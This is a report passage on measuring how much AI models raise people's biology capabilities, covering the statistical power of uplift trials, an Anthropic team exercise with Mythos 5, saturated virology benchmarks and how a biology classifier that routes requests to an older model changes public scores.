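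Physical work can also hide a real improvement in a model. Suppose a novice has to choose the right procedure and then carry it out by hand. If a better model raises the chance of choosing correctly from 40% to 80%, but the chance of carrying it out stays at 10%, completion rises only from 4% to 8%. A trial would need about 550 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that 4-point difference.

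Hong and colleagues had 76 participants in one group and 77 in the other. They had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group using models to complete the work, but it was much harder than expected. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

Uplift can also rise without a better model. In a 2026 exercise by Anthropic, six biologists with doctorates each teamed up with an expert in using AI and used Mythos 5 to design a way to protect a crop from disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist outperformed all three teams with one. Anthropic takes this to suggest that the model can substitute for some specialist knowledge.

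Every team in the exercise had AI, so it didn't measure uplift directly. If all six teams had been equally good, non-specialists would still have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. But each team had someone whose job was to get the most out of the model, and the novices in the laboratory did not. Anthropic says that scientific performance still depends heavily on this kind of skill and falls quickly when users direct the model poorly. Better training for users, or software that prompted the model for them, could therefore raise uplift even if benchmark scores stayed the same.

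### Biology scores in 2026

By June 2026, leading models scored far above experts on written virology questions. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored 56% on the troubleshooting test, about the same as Mythos Preview, while experts averaged 22.1%. SecureBio found that an unreleased model outperformed every expert who had taken the test. Scores on such questions no longer show how much a model adds to expert knowledge, and the developers rely more on exercises with human participants.

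Small changes in a model's behaviour can move the remaining scores across important thresholds. On one long virology task, where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and Mythos 5 scored 0.77. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that left out small steps the marking scheme rewards, and doesn't consider it a real loss of ability.

Safeguards can create an even larger difference between models with identical weights. Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, routes a request to an older model, Opus 4.8, when a classifier detects certain biology topics. If that happened on every question in the troubleshooting test, Fable 5 would score 47% instead of 56%. A member of the public comparing Fable 5 with an earlier Claude model could therefore be measuring Opus 4.8.

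The developers say little about what caused the gains in biology. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is the clearest exception, because OpenAI gave it extra life-science training and expected better biology scores. For its o-series as a whole, OpenAI credited reasoning and more computation at test time, but did not separate biology from other fields. Anthropic said human research advances drove Mythos Preview's progress, but it was also describing general capability.

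None of these comparisons isolates the effect of pretraining scale in biology. Outsiders can't separate the effects of the later stages of Mythos Preview's training either. Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several snapshots of the model but reports only the highest score on each test. That is a sensible way to estimate the most the model can do, but it doesn't show how the scores changed during training.
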